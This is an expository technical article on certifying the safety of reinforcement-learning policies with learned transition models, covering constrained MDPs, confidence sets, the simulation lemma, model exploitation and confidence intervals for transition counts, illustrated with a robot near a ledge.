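# Certifying Safety with Learned Transition Models in Reinforcement Learning

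## What a safety certificate for a learned policy claims

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a control program learns from experience which actions bring it the most reward. Much of that experience comes from trial and error, which is harmless in a video game but can damage a physical machine or hurt someone. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns how the environment responds to actions, so it can predict the results of a course of action before taking it. These predictions can also support a proof of safety, but the proof has to allow for errors in them because they come from limited data.

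The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) defines an MDP by a set of states with a starting state, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a transition function. The transition function gives P(s′ | s, a), the probability that state s′ comes next when the agent takes action a in state s. This probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A transition model is a description of these probabilities, whether learned or given.

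Suppose a wheeled robot crosses a raised platform with an open ledge along one side. Its state is either the platform cell it occupies or "fallen". In each cell it can drive forward, steer away from the ledge or stop. The shortest route takes ten moves along the ledge, and on each move a wheel slips over the edge with some small probability q. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "always drive along the ledge" or "cross to the wall first". The horizon is the number of steps over which safety matters, here ten. For the ledge policy, the probability of a fall within the horizon is 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰, which is about 0.996% if q is 0.001. The builders do not know q and have to estimate it from test moves.

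### What "safe" can mean

The most common requirement limits the expected total cost. Each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the agent must maximise reward while keeping the average total cost of a run at or below a limit d. An MDP with such a limit is called a constrained MDP. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the condition over T steps as E[c(x₀, a₀) + … + c(x_{T−1}, a_{T−1})] ≤ d, where E is the average over the randomness in a run. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that total cost has the same mathematical structure as total reward, which lets researchers adapt existing methods.

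A limit on average cost can still allow rare disasters, though. Suppose scraping a wheel has a cost of 1, a fall has a cost of 100, and the limit is 1. A policy that scrapes a wheel once in every run and a policy that falls in 1 run out of 100 but otherwise runs perfectly both have an expected cost of 1, so both meet the limit. For this reason, *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) limits the probability of a high-cost run instead of the average cost.

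A limit on the failure probability, the probability that the agent reaches an unsafe state when it runs the policy, directly limits the chance of a fall. Wachi and colleagues show that if each step in an unsafe state costs 1, the probability of ever entering such a state cannot exceed the expected number of steps spent there. A cost limit of 0.01 therefore guarantees a failure probability of at most 1%. A policy can still meet that 1% limit and exceed the cost limit. Suppose a wheel hanging over the ledge counts as unsafe, and this happens in one run out of 200, after which the robot stays stuck for eight steps. The failure probability is 0.5%, but the expected cost is 0.04, four times the limit. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) also compares the two requirements and notes that, with a suitable cost, the cost limit can imply the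 probability limit but is not equivalent to it.

For a machine that runs indefinitely, the natural requirement is that it never leaves a safe region. The robot can be on the platform and still be outside that region. If it rolls towards the ledge at 0.5 metres per second and can brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared, it needs at least 12.5 centimetres to stop. At 10 centimetres from the ledge, it is still on the platform but can't avoid going over. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that with limited control inputs, a permitted state may lead to a violation whatever the controller does.

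Control engineers therefore look for a smaller region that the system never has to leave. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calls a set control invariant if, from every state in it, some sequence of controls keeps the system in the set forever. The set is forward invariant under a given policy if every path that starts in it stays there. If the robot is moving towards the ledge at speed v, it is in a control invariant set as long as it is at least v²/2 metres from the ledge, because full braking keeps it in the set. The guarantee needs a bound on how far disturbances can push the system. If the robot has a 0.1% chance of slipping on every move along the ledge, it has a 63% chance of falling within 1,000 moves and is certain to fall eventually. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) accordingly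 defines its safe set as the largest region that a controller can hold against every disturbance in an estimated set.

Wang and colleagues use "safety certificate" to mean a function that establishes such a region. For the robot, this function is the distance to the ledge minus the braking distance. For a policy based on a learned model, a safety certificate is a proof that the policy meets its safety requirement under every transition model that the data do not rule out.

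### Two uncertainties and two probabilities

Even if the builders knew q exactly, they could not predict whether the next move would slip. This randomness is aleatoric uncertainty, and it remains however much data they collect. Their ignorance of q is epistemic uncertainty, which more test moves can reduce. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) quotes the example of a weather forecaster who may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may estimate it at 20% from too little data to be confident in that estimate. The robot's case involves both kinds of uncertainty. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) describes such a case, an MDP with unknown transition probabilities, as epistemic uncertainty about aleatoric uncertainty.

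A range of possible probabilities can reflect real variation as well as a lack of data. If the platform is dry on some days and wet on others, q itself varies, and more testing will not shrink the range to a point. Suilen and colleagues warn that whether data can reduce the uncertainty is a separate assumption that must be justified case by case.

Suppose a certificate states "95% confidence that failures occur in under 1% of runs", and the robot has made 3,000 independent test moves on a floor-level copy of the ledge without slipping. If the slip probability q per move were 0.001 or more, the probability of seeing no slips would be at most 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The builders therefore keep only the values of q below 0.001. The transition models with these values form a confidence set, which is a set built from data that contains the true model with a stated probability, here 95%. The remaining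 5% is the confidence error, δ, the allowed probability that the set does not contain the true model. The 1% is a limit on the failure probability, since for every q in the set a ten-move run ends in a fall less than 1% of the time.

The 5% limits the chance that testing produces a set that misses the robot's true q, and the 1% limits how often a certified robot falls when the set contains it. If 1,000 workshops each built a robot of this kind and tested it in the same way, on average at least 950 would obtain a set that contains their robot's true q, and any robot they certified would fall in under 1% of its runs. Up to about 50 workshops would, by chance, obtain a set that misses the true q. Their robots might fall in 3% of runs, or in 30%, and the workshops could not tell from their records that their set was wrong.

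More test data can lower either the bound on the failure probability or δ. After another 3,000 test moves without a slip, the builders could halve their bound on q, and with it the failure bound, at the same δ. Or they could keep the bound on q and cut δ from 5% to about 0.25%. Neither choice makes the robot slip less often, which would take better wheels or another route. Adding the failure bound and δ shows that the probability of a fall on the first certified run, counting bad luck in the testing as well as on the ledge, is at most 6%. By this sum, an overall bound of 1% would need δ below 1%.

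The symbol δ means different things in different papers. Lu and Yi use δ for the allowed probability of violating the constraint and ζ for the confidence error. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses δ for the confidence level, which is 0.95 in its experiments.

### The argument behind the certificate

Most methods for certifying a policy with a learned model rest on the same short argument:

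1. The confidence set contains the true transition model with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. The policy meets the safety requirement under every model in the set.
3. Therefore the policy meets the requirement in the real system with probability at least 1 − δ.

To cover every model in the set, it is enough to find the worst one. A policy's robust value is its worst value under any model in the set. For the robot, this is the failure probability as q approaches 0.001. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) concludes for rewards that, with the stated confidence, the policy's true value is no worse than the robust value computed from the set.

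The safety argument holds even though the agent picks its policy after seeing the data. Picking the best-looking of many candidates normally makes a statistical test unreliable, but the statistical part of this argument concerns only the transition model. If the set of models contains the true one, it does so whichever policy the agent chooses. Lu and Yi use this to avoid correcting for the number of policies, which can grow exponentially with the number of states. Ten cells with two actions each already allow 1,024 policies.

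Whether the set contains the true model depends on where the data came from. The 3,000 test moves are evidence about the real ledge only if q is the same there as it was in the test. If the copy had a rougher floor, or the wheels have worn since, the 95% no longer applies. The state must also include whatever affects the next move. If a loaded robot slips more than an empty one and the state omits the load, there is no single q to bound.

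Leaving out the confidence set and treating estimated probabilities as exact is riskier still. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested this with shields, components that replace unproven actions with safe ones, on two variants of each of three simulated tasks. Shields built from point estimates often missed the required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes, while shields built from confidence sets met it. Each measurement used 15 runs, averaged over three random seeds. That is enough to reveal large violations but far too few to confirm a failure probability of 1%, so assurance about small probabilities has to come from the proof.

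Checking a policy exactly against every model in the set is often infeasible. Vignola and colleagues replace the worst case over all plausible dynamics with a finite sample of them. They derive how many samples the guarantee needs and observe that far fewer give safe policies in practice, which is encouraging, though the proof does not cover this. The check can also end without a result, because no policy passes when the set is too large. Lu and Yi's algorithm then returns "UNRESOLVED", and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues could not build a shield from small samples for a slippery version of the game Pac-Man. These are the right outcomes, though they leave the user without a policy.

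The proof's conclusion applies in reality only to the requirement and policy used in the proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a general framework for AI systems with quantitative guarantees, defines every such guarantee relative to a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. If the specification lists only falling as unsafe, a certified robot may still drop a part on someone. The software must also meet the theorem's assumptions. Mestres and colleagues, who trained policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone without a transition model, acknowledge that their implementation does not meet some of the assumptions in their own theory.

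### Why some prior knowledge is unavoidable

Suppose the robot has never entered one corner of the platform. The corner could be ordinary floor, or the floor there could give way whatever the robot does, even if it stops. The robot's observations fit both transition models equally well, so a confidence set that assumes nothing about unvisited cells must include both, and any policy that goes through the corner has a robust failure probability of 1. Before its first move, the robot has visited no cells, so the same is true of every cell, including the one it stands on, and no policy can be certified.

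Work on quite different systems reaches the same conclusion. For finite MDPs, *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) states that without prior knowledge, safety cannot be guaranteed at the first step or at later ones. For linear systems, *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) notes that no first action is safe for all values of the unknown parameters. It also examines how little prior knowledge is enough. Apart from vanishing terms, one of its two main assumptions is that some safe controller can be identified, and safe learning is clearly impossible if this assumption fails.

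In a finite system, we often don't know which transitions are possible. Counting observed transitions cannot settle this, because one that has never appeared may just be rare. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that they know the possible transitions or that each has at least a known minimum probability. Even when the possible next states are known, *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) can only bound the probability of reaching each one after an untried action between a small positive number and 1, which rules out almost nothing.

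In a continuous system, the usual assumption is that the dynamics are smooth. If the robot drifts 1 millimetre per move at 20 centimetres from the ledge, and the drift can change by at most 1 millimetre for each centimetre of position, then at 15 centimetres it drifts at most 6 millimetres per move. Without such a limit, the measurement at 20 centimetres would not bound the drift at 15. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) point out in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* that in a discontinuous system even a slight change of policy can produce drastically different behaviour. They assume smooth dynamics, an initial policy that is safe in a small region, and a well-calibrated learned model, meaning one whose stated error bounds contain the true dynamics everywhere with probability at least 1 − δ.

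*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) lets an agent with no prior knowledge of its environment consult a mentor who has that knowledge. The method still needs a measure of how similar two states are.

### Safe throughout learning or only at the end

Wachi and colleagues sort algorithms by when the safety requirement holds. Many algorithms aim to meet it once learning has converged and may violate it before then. That is acceptable in a simulator, where a fall does no damage. On the real platform, the builders need the policy of every episode, including the first, to keep its expected cost below the limit under the true dynamics, as Vignola and colleagues require.

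The data a method needs often shows what its guarantee covers. Lu and Yi's model-based algorithm samples the next state for every action in every state, including unsafe actions, so its certificate covers only the policy it returns. The shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues protect the agent during and after learning, but only once they are in place. In the experiments, the data for building them came from a simulator, again with samples of every action in every state.

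Requiring safety throughout learning makes a given confidence error δ harder to achieve, because the agent rebuilds its confidence set as data arrive and every version has to contain the true model. If twenty sets each had a confidence error of 5% and their errors were independent, the probability that at least one set missed the true model would be 64%. One remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of confidence sets that are all valid together, however often anyone inspects the data. Mestres and colleagues instead divide the allowed error among the policy updates, so an overall 5% across 1,000 updates leaves 0.005% for each. This is practical because the number of trial runs they need per update grows only with the logarithm of the inverse of that error.

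The probability of failure also accumulates over repeated runs, and better statistics cannot prevent this. A robot that falls in 1% of its runs has an 87% chance of falling at least once in 200 independent training runs. To keep that chance at 1%, the builders would have to certify that the robot has at most about a 0.005% chance of falling in each run.

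## How model errors grow into errors about safety

A safety requirement covers a whole run, but a transition model predicts one step at a time. The simulation lemma bounds how wrong a long prediction can be when every one-step prediction is nearly right. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published it in 2002 in their work on efficient exploration.

The version used here measures one-step error by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two distributions assign to each outcome. Suppose the model predicts that the robot's next cell will be A, B or C with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the true probabilities are 0.88, 0.09 and 0.03. The absolute differences are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, so the distance is 0.02. The model's probability that the next cell is in any given set is therefore off by at most 0.02.

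### From one step to a whole run

Suppose this distance is at most ε for every action in every state. Suppose also that a fallen robot stays in the state "fallen" for good. The probability of a fall within H steps is then the probability of being in that state after step H. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, follow the overlap between the model's predictions and reality:

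1. The overlap of two distributions is the probability they have in common. For each state, take the smaller of its two probabilities, then add these up. In the example, this gives 0.88 + 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.98. The overlap always equals 1 minus the total variation distance.
2. At the start, the robot is in the same state in the model and in reality, so the overlap is 1.
3. After t steps, the shared probability lies on the same states in both. From each of these states, at least a fraction 1 − ε of it moves on to the same next states in both. The overlap after t + 1 steps is therefore at least 1 − ε times the overlap after t steps.
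4. After H steps, the overlap is at least (1 − ε)^H.
5. Only the remaining probability can end in a fall in reality but not in the model. The true failure probability therefore exceeds the predicted one by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^H.

This limit is never more than Hε and is close to Hε when Hε is small. (Lobel and Parr use the L1 distance, which is twice the total variation distance, so their formulas contain half their error term where ε stands here.)

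With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the error in the predicted failure probability can reach 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percentage points. If the model predicts a failure probability of 1%, the lemma guarantees only that the true probability is at most about 10.5%. To certify a bound of 1.5%, the builders would have to cut ε to about 0.00005.

Total cost is more sensitive, because one wrong step can change the cost of every later step. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1. After t moves, the expected cost of the next step is off by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^t, or about tε. Over H steps, these errors sum to at most H(H − 1)ε/2, which grows with the square of the horizon. For H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the exact sum is about 4.8, so a run with a predicted cost of 1 could cost 5.8 on average. Over 200 steps, the possible error is about 18.6, almost four times as large.

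Many papers use a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 instead of a fixed horizon. A cost t steps ahead is then multiplied by γ^t. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99. The classic lemma then limits the error in total discounted cost to γε/(1 − γ)².

The classic limit can exceed the largest possible cost because its proof adds another ε of misplaced probability at every step, even after all the probability has been misplaced. For γ = 0.999 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 9,990, although the total cost cannot exceed 1,000. Lobel and Parr's overlap argument gives a limit of γε/((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − ε))), which is about 909 here. The two limits nearly agree when ε is much smaller than 1 − γ.

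### When the bound is tight and when it is pessimistic

Lobel and Parr use a two-state example to prove that no smaller bound holds in general. The ledge example is similar. Suppose the model predicts that the wheels never slip, but the true slip probability q is 0.001, so the one-step error is 0.001. Over 100 moves the model predicts no falls, but the robot falls in 9.5% of runs, which is the most the lemma allows. The model makes the same mistake in the same direction at every step, and the robot cannot recover from a fall.

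Most errors do less harm. If the model predicts the wrong cell, but that cell is as far from the ledge as the correct one, the failure probability may hardly change. An error in a cell that the policy never enters has no effect. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version of the lemma that accounts for this by averaging the one-step error over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model.

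Suppose the error is at most 0.0001 in well-tested cells and 0.001 elsewhere, and a policy makes 95 of its 100 moves in well-tested cells. Summing the errors along the route gives an upper bound of 1.45 percentage points on the error in the failure probability, instead of 9.5. A policy that stays mostly in well-tested cells is therefore easier to certify, even if it is no safer.

### Exponential growth in continuous systems

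In a continuous system, the total variation distance can be too strict. Suppose a model without randomness predicts that the robot will stop 100 millimetres from the ledge, and it stops at 101. The two distributions don't overlap, so the total variation distance between them is 1, the same as if the model had been wrong by a metre. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) therefore uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far, on average, probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, and is 1 millimetre in this example.

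Such errors can grow from step to step. Suppose the platform is slightly domed, so that each step multiplies the robot's distance from the centre line by 1.1. If the model misplaces the robot by 1 millimetre, the next step stretches this error to 1.1 millimetres, and the next prediction can add another millimetre. The factor 1.1 is a Lipschitz constant, K, which is the most by which one step can multiply the distance between two states. If each one-step prediction is off by at most Δ, the error after n steps is at most

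Δ(1 + K + K² + … + K^(n−1)).

With Δ = 1 millimetre and K = 1, the bound after 50 steps is 50 millimetres. With K = 1.1, it is 1.16 metres after 50 steps and 138 metres after 100, far wider than any platform. With K = 0.9, it never exceeds 10 millimetres. Asadi and colleagues show that K can be the constant of the model or of the real system, whichever is smaller, and that the bound is tight for linear systems without randomness.

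Random noise can limit the effect of model errors on the predicted failure probability. Suppose Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 millimetres disturbs every step, and the model predicts the average next position to within 0.025 millimetres. The predicted and true bell curves then almost coincide, with a total variation distance of about 0.4 times the error divided by the standard deviation, or 0.001. The overlap argument works as it does in a finite system, so after 100 steps the failure probability is off by at most 9.5 percentage points, even with K = 1.1. The dome still magnifies the error, but it magnifies the noise too, so the error stays small compared with the spread of possible positions.

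Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Information Theoretic Regret Bounds for Online Nonlinear Control*, prove a simulation lemma for this case. The model underestimates the expected total cost by at most

√(H · V) × √(E[Σ min(e²/σ², 1)]).

Here e is the error in the predicted average next state at each step, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and V is the average squared total cost of a run. The sum is over the H steps, and E is the average over runs of the real system. The limit contains no Lipschitz constant, so the dynamics need not be smooth. If each step costs at most 1 and every prediction is off by at most e, the limit is H²e/σ, which grows with the square of the horizon, as in the finite case.

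Vignola and colleagues assume Gaussian noise so that they can use this lemma. They could allow sub-Gaussian noise, a broader class, if the costs, rewards, dynamics and policies were Lipschitz continuous. The amount of data they need would then grow exponentially with the horizon.

The lemma is of little use for a nearly noiseless machine, though, because if the noise were ten times weaker, the model would have to be ten times more accurate to give the same bound. The noise must also be independent from step to step and disturb every part of the state. A robot whose next position follows exactly from its current position and speed does not meet the second condition.

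### Why a low average error is not enough

All these bounds require the one-step error to be small wherever the policy goes, but training usually achieves only a low average error on the recorded data. Suppose 1% of the recorded moves are next to the ledge, where the robot slips 10% of the time, and the model predicts no slips anywhere. Its average one-step error on the data is only 0.001. But a policy that makes ten moves next to the ledge falls in 65% of runs, while the model predicts that it never falls.

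*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a simulation lemma for a policy that differs from the one that collected the data. Its bound has one term for the model's average error on that data and another for how far the two policies differ. Training the model more accurately reduces only the first term.

Training also gives little weight to rare events, because they add little to the average error. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a model that predicts images but cannot represent everything in them. It may reduce its error more by predicting the background than by following a small moving object, which could be something a robot must not hit.

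Optimisation can make errors about safety larger, because it tends to select policies whose risk the model underestimates. Suppose 1,000 candidate policies all have a true failure probability of 5%, and the model's estimates of this probability have independent random errors with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The policy with the lowest estimate will then appear to fail in only about 1.8% of runs, although it is no safer than the others.

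Researchers call this model exploitation. *RENEW* (2026) describes it as the central vulnerability of model-based reinforcement learning. A policy finds transitions that the model predicts wrongly and uses them to earn returns that do not carry over to the real environment. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to survive incoming fireballs inside a learned model of the video game Doom. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that the agent found a way to extinguish the fireballs, which is impossible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that such a policy usually reaches states far from the training data, where the model is wrong.

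*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that an improved model can still be exploitable, meaning that some policy is better than another in the model but worse in reality. In a finite MDP where the agent can choose any mixture of actions in each state, every model is exploitable unless policies have exactly the same ranking in the model as in reality. The only exceptions are trivial cases in which all policies are equally good.

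The proof considers small changes to a policy. If a change raises the policy's value in the model but lowers it in reality, the old and new policies are ranked in opposite order by the two values. Avoiding this requires the two values to rise and fall together under every small change, which would make them rank all policies identically. Such reversals can still occur when the agent is limited to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies.

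Large reversals in the ranking of two policies are avoidable over short horizons. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and the model's one-step error is at most ε. If the effective horizon is shorter than √(m/ε), one policy's return cannot be more than m above another's in the model and more than m below it in reality. For ε = 0.001 and m = 1, the limit is about 32 steps. With the same m, a horizon of 100 steps would require ε to be about 0.0001.

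A safety certificate does not require the model to rank policies correctly. If the error bound ε holds in every state, the simulation lemma covers every policy, including one found by exploiting the model's errors. This is why Lobel and Parr can show that the policy that is best in the model performs worse in reality than the true best policy by at most twice the lemma's bound. Exploitation invalidates a proof when the error bound is missing or wrong in the states that the optimiser finds.

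Agents do not always exploit model errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns for a task in which an agent swings up a two-link pendulum. Over three random seeds, with ten test episodes each, the differences were small, probably because the method predicts only a short way ahead and makes a new plan at every step. The survey *World Models* (2026) also lists short predictions as a common remedy.

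This remedy is less suited to safety, because the robot must still avoid falling after the shorter prediction ends. If the robot is already too close to the ledge to brake in time, a prediction covering the next tenth of a second may still show it on the platform.

### Prediction accuracy and control performance

An accurate model can also lead to poor decisions. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) attributed this to training the model to make good predictions but using it to choose good actions. They trained 1,000 models for balancing a pole on a cart and 2,400 for a simulated running robot, then compared each model's prediction score with the reward a controller earned using it. Better predictions on data from expert runs tended to go with higher rewards, but there was no clear trend for predictions on data from the whole range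 of states.

They then altered the last layer of one of the cart models, about 1% of its parameters, searching for changes that would worsen control without worsening predictions. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the prediction score improved slightly.

The same mismatch appears in latent world models, which predict a compressed code for each image instead of the image itself. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) compared three trained versions of one such model in a simulated arena with two rooms. Their one-step errors differed by a factor of seven. The more accurate versions reached more of the nearby goals, but the least accurate version did best when the goals were far away, and the other two then ended up farther from the goal than an agent that moved at random. These results come from one task and a single random seed. Results also depend heavily on the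 test. In another comparison, changing only how the test set the goals cut one version's success rate from 84% to 8%.

*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) partly explains why a model with low prediction error can still mislead a planner. A planner compares the predicted outcomes of different actions from the same starting point. An error shared by all the predictions may leave their order unchanged, while a smaller error in the differences between them can reverse it.

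Min and colleagues tested four kinds of model on four tasks. In 14 of the 16 combinations, the shared error was the larger part of the total error. But in 6 of those 14, removing only the error in the differences led to better choices than removing only the shared error, even though it left a larger total error. In the other combinations, the comparison was inconclusive on at least one measure.

They also report an extreme case in which removing a component that keeps the codes for different images apart made the codes collapse. Prediction error fell by four orders of magnitude because there was little left to predict, but success fell on every task.

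A low prediction error is useful evidence about a model, but it cannot replace a test of the policy. *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026) varied a factor that scales the model's response. Setting this factor to zero increased the error of five-step predictions and reduced success in all nine settings. But models with similar five-step errors still differed in success, and which ones did better depended on the task. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026) similarly criticizes benchmarks that score predictions without carrying out the resulting plans.

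These experiments measured rewards or task success, not safety. A low average error is even less useful for a safety certificate, which has to hold in the rare states where failures begin. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) points out that a closer analysis cannot remove the simulation lemma's dependence on the horizon, and concludes that progress has to come from better training objectives. The evidence for such objectives is mixed so far. In 72 training runs, Min and colleagues found that some new objectives improved predictions of the differences between actions, but could not confirm any gain in control.

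### From accuracy to data

The random error in an estimated probability shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving the error takes four times as much data. Certifying 1.5% in the 100-step example required ε to be about 0.00005. The builders would need about 380 million observations to estimate a probability near one half that precisely with 95% confidence. With a good interval formula, bounding a probability near zero takes far fewer observations. For example, 60,000 test moves without a slip would show with 95% confidence that q is below 0.00005.

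For total cost, the lemma's error of about H²ε suggests that the amount of data has to grow with the fourth power of the horizon. A more careful analysis reduces this to the third power. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, consider a constrained MDP with S states and A actions, in which a simulator can supply the next state for any action in any state. They state the constraint as a minimum for a second reward, which is equivalent to a cost limit. Suppose the builders accept a loss of up to η in total reward and allow the policy to exceed its cost limit by up to η as well. Leaving out constants and minor logarithmic factors, the number of samples they need is

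S · A · log(1/δ) / ((1 − γ)³η²).

An MDP with no cost limit needs about the same number. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) gives a corresponding result for unconstrained problems with a fixed horizon, where the number of episodes grows as S · A · H³/η².

If the policy must not exceed the limit at all, the number rises to

S · A · log(1/δ) / ((1 − γ)⁵η²ζ²).

Here ζ is the Slater constant, the amount by which the most cautious policy stays below the limit. Vaswani and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can succeed with substantially fewer samples in the worst case.

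Because the estimated cost may be too low, the agent has to plan for a limit stricter than the real one by a safety margin Δ. The margin must be at least as large as the estimation error, and it reduces the reward. One way to lower the expected cost by Δ is to use the most cautious policy in a fraction Δ/ζ of all runs, where ζ is the slack, the amount by which that policy's expected cost falls below the real limit. Total reward is at most 1/(1 − γ), so this loses at most Δ/(ζ(1 − γ)). To keep the loss within η, the builders need a margin no larger than η(1 − γ)ζ, and they have to estimate the cost at least that accurately. When ζ is small, even a small margin requires the agent to use the most cautious policy often.

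Suppose the robot has ten cells and three actions, γ is 0.99, and the builders accept a loss of 5 out of a possible total reward of 100. The table leaves out constants and logarithms, so only the ratios between its rows are meaningful.

| Requirement | Accuracy needed in the cost estimate | Relative number of samples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of up to 5 allowed | 5 | 1.2 million |
| No violation, slack of 50 | 2.5 | 4.8 million |
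| No violation, slack of 10 | 0.5 | 120 million |
| No violation, slack of 1 | 0.05 | 12 billion |

The builders may save more data by loosening the cost limit or finding a more cautious policy than by any improvement in statistics. By comparison, cutting δ from 5% to 0.005% takes only about 3.3 times as many samples.

Later results extend these bounds. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) finds that the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of constraints if small violations are acceptable. If no violation is allowed, its bound grows with the cube of that number, though less data may be enough. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) studies long-run averages instead of discounted totals, and its bound for zero violation again contains the factor 1/(η²ζ²).

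The algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues returns a mixture of policies, and its "zero violation" guarantee applies only to the mixture's expected cost. An individual policy in the mixture may exceed the limit if others stay far enough below it. The guarantee also holds only with high probability.

The bounds also assume that the simulator supplies the same number of samples for every action in every state. With a fixed set of recorded data, the amount of data needed depends on how well the data cover the states that the policy visits. Steier describes a coefficient for coverage that multiplies this amount and becomes infinite if the policy visits states that the data do not cover, such as the unvisited corner of the platform.

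## Building confidence sets from transition counts

In a finite system, the builders can bound the one-step error by counting transitions. They record the next state each time the robot tries an action in a cell. If the robot has tried the action n times there and reached a particular next state k times, the frequency p̂ = k/n estimates the probability p of that transition.

*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes the standard next step, which is to replace each frequency with an interval that contains the true probability at a stated confidence level. If the robot has never tried an action, the interval for every next state is 0 to 1. The result is an interval MDP, whose transition probabilities are given only as intervals.

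### Three ways to compute an interval

Let δ′ be the allowed probability that one interval misses the true p. If the tries are independent, Hoeffding's inequality gives the interval

p̂ ± √(ln(2/δ′) / (2n)).

A single try has variance p(1 − p), which is largest at p = ½ and almost zero for a very rare transition. Hoeffding's margin depends only on n and δ′, so it has to be wide enough for p = ½.

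The empirical Bernstein interval estimates the variance from the same data:

p̂ ± [√(2v ln(3/δ′) / n) + 7 ln(3/δ′) / (3(n − 1))].

Here v is the sample variance, which for counts is p̂(1 − p̂)n/(n − 1). The logarithm contains a 3 because three statements could be wrong: the bound on the variance, the upper limit and the lower limit. Maurer and Pontil (2009) derived the underlying bound in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a one-sided version with ln(2/δ′) and notes that estimating the variance loosens the bound relatively little.

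The Clopper–Pearson interval is computed directly from the binomial distribution. Its upper end is the p at which k or fewer occurrences in n tries would have probability δ′/2, and its lower end is the p at which k or more would have that probability. If k is 0, the lower end is 0. Statisticians often call this interval exact, although for many values of p it contains the true value more often than required.

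Some familiar intervals are unsuitable for a proof because their true coverage can fall below the stated level. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) reject several of these in *What Are the Odds?*, including the Wald interval, which adds and subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard error. When k is 0, the Wald interval has zero width, so a single try without a slip would appear to prove that slips are impossible.

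### Dividing δ among the transitions

A certificate needs all the intervals to be right at once. If each of N intervals misses its true value with probability at most δ/N, the probability that at least one misses is at most the sum of these probabilities, δ. This union bound holds even when the errors are related, as they are for different next states of the same action. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) divides δ among Hoeffding intervals in this way to build a shield from a learned model.

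Suppose the robot has tried one action 1,000 times in one cell and has moved to cell A 900 times, to B 80 times and to C 20 times. With δ = 5% for this action, each of the three intervals is allowed about a 1.67% chance of missing the true transition probability.

| Next cell | Frequency | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.851 to 0.949 | 0.857 to 0.943 | 0.875 to 0.922 |
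| B | 0.08 | 0.031 to 0.129 | 0.040 to 0.120 | 0.061 to 0.103 |
| C | 0.02 | 0 to 0.069 | 0 to 0.046 | 0.011 to 0.033 |

If C is next to the ledge, the same data give a risk that the builders have to plan for of 3.3% with one formula and 6.9% with another.

Because of the logarithm in these formulas, the number of tries needed grows slowly as δ is divided among more transitions. Ten cells with three actions per cell and three possible next states per action give 90 transitions. Showing that a transition with no recorded occurrences has a probability below some small limit then takes 2.5 times as many tries per action as it would with a single transition. With a million transitions, it takes 5.6 times as many.

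Meggendorfer and colleagues also split δ into fewer shares. An action with two possible next states needs only one interval, because the two probabilities add up to 1. Transitions that cannot affect the answer need no share. For example, when the question is whether the robot ever falls, transitions after a fall are irrelevant.

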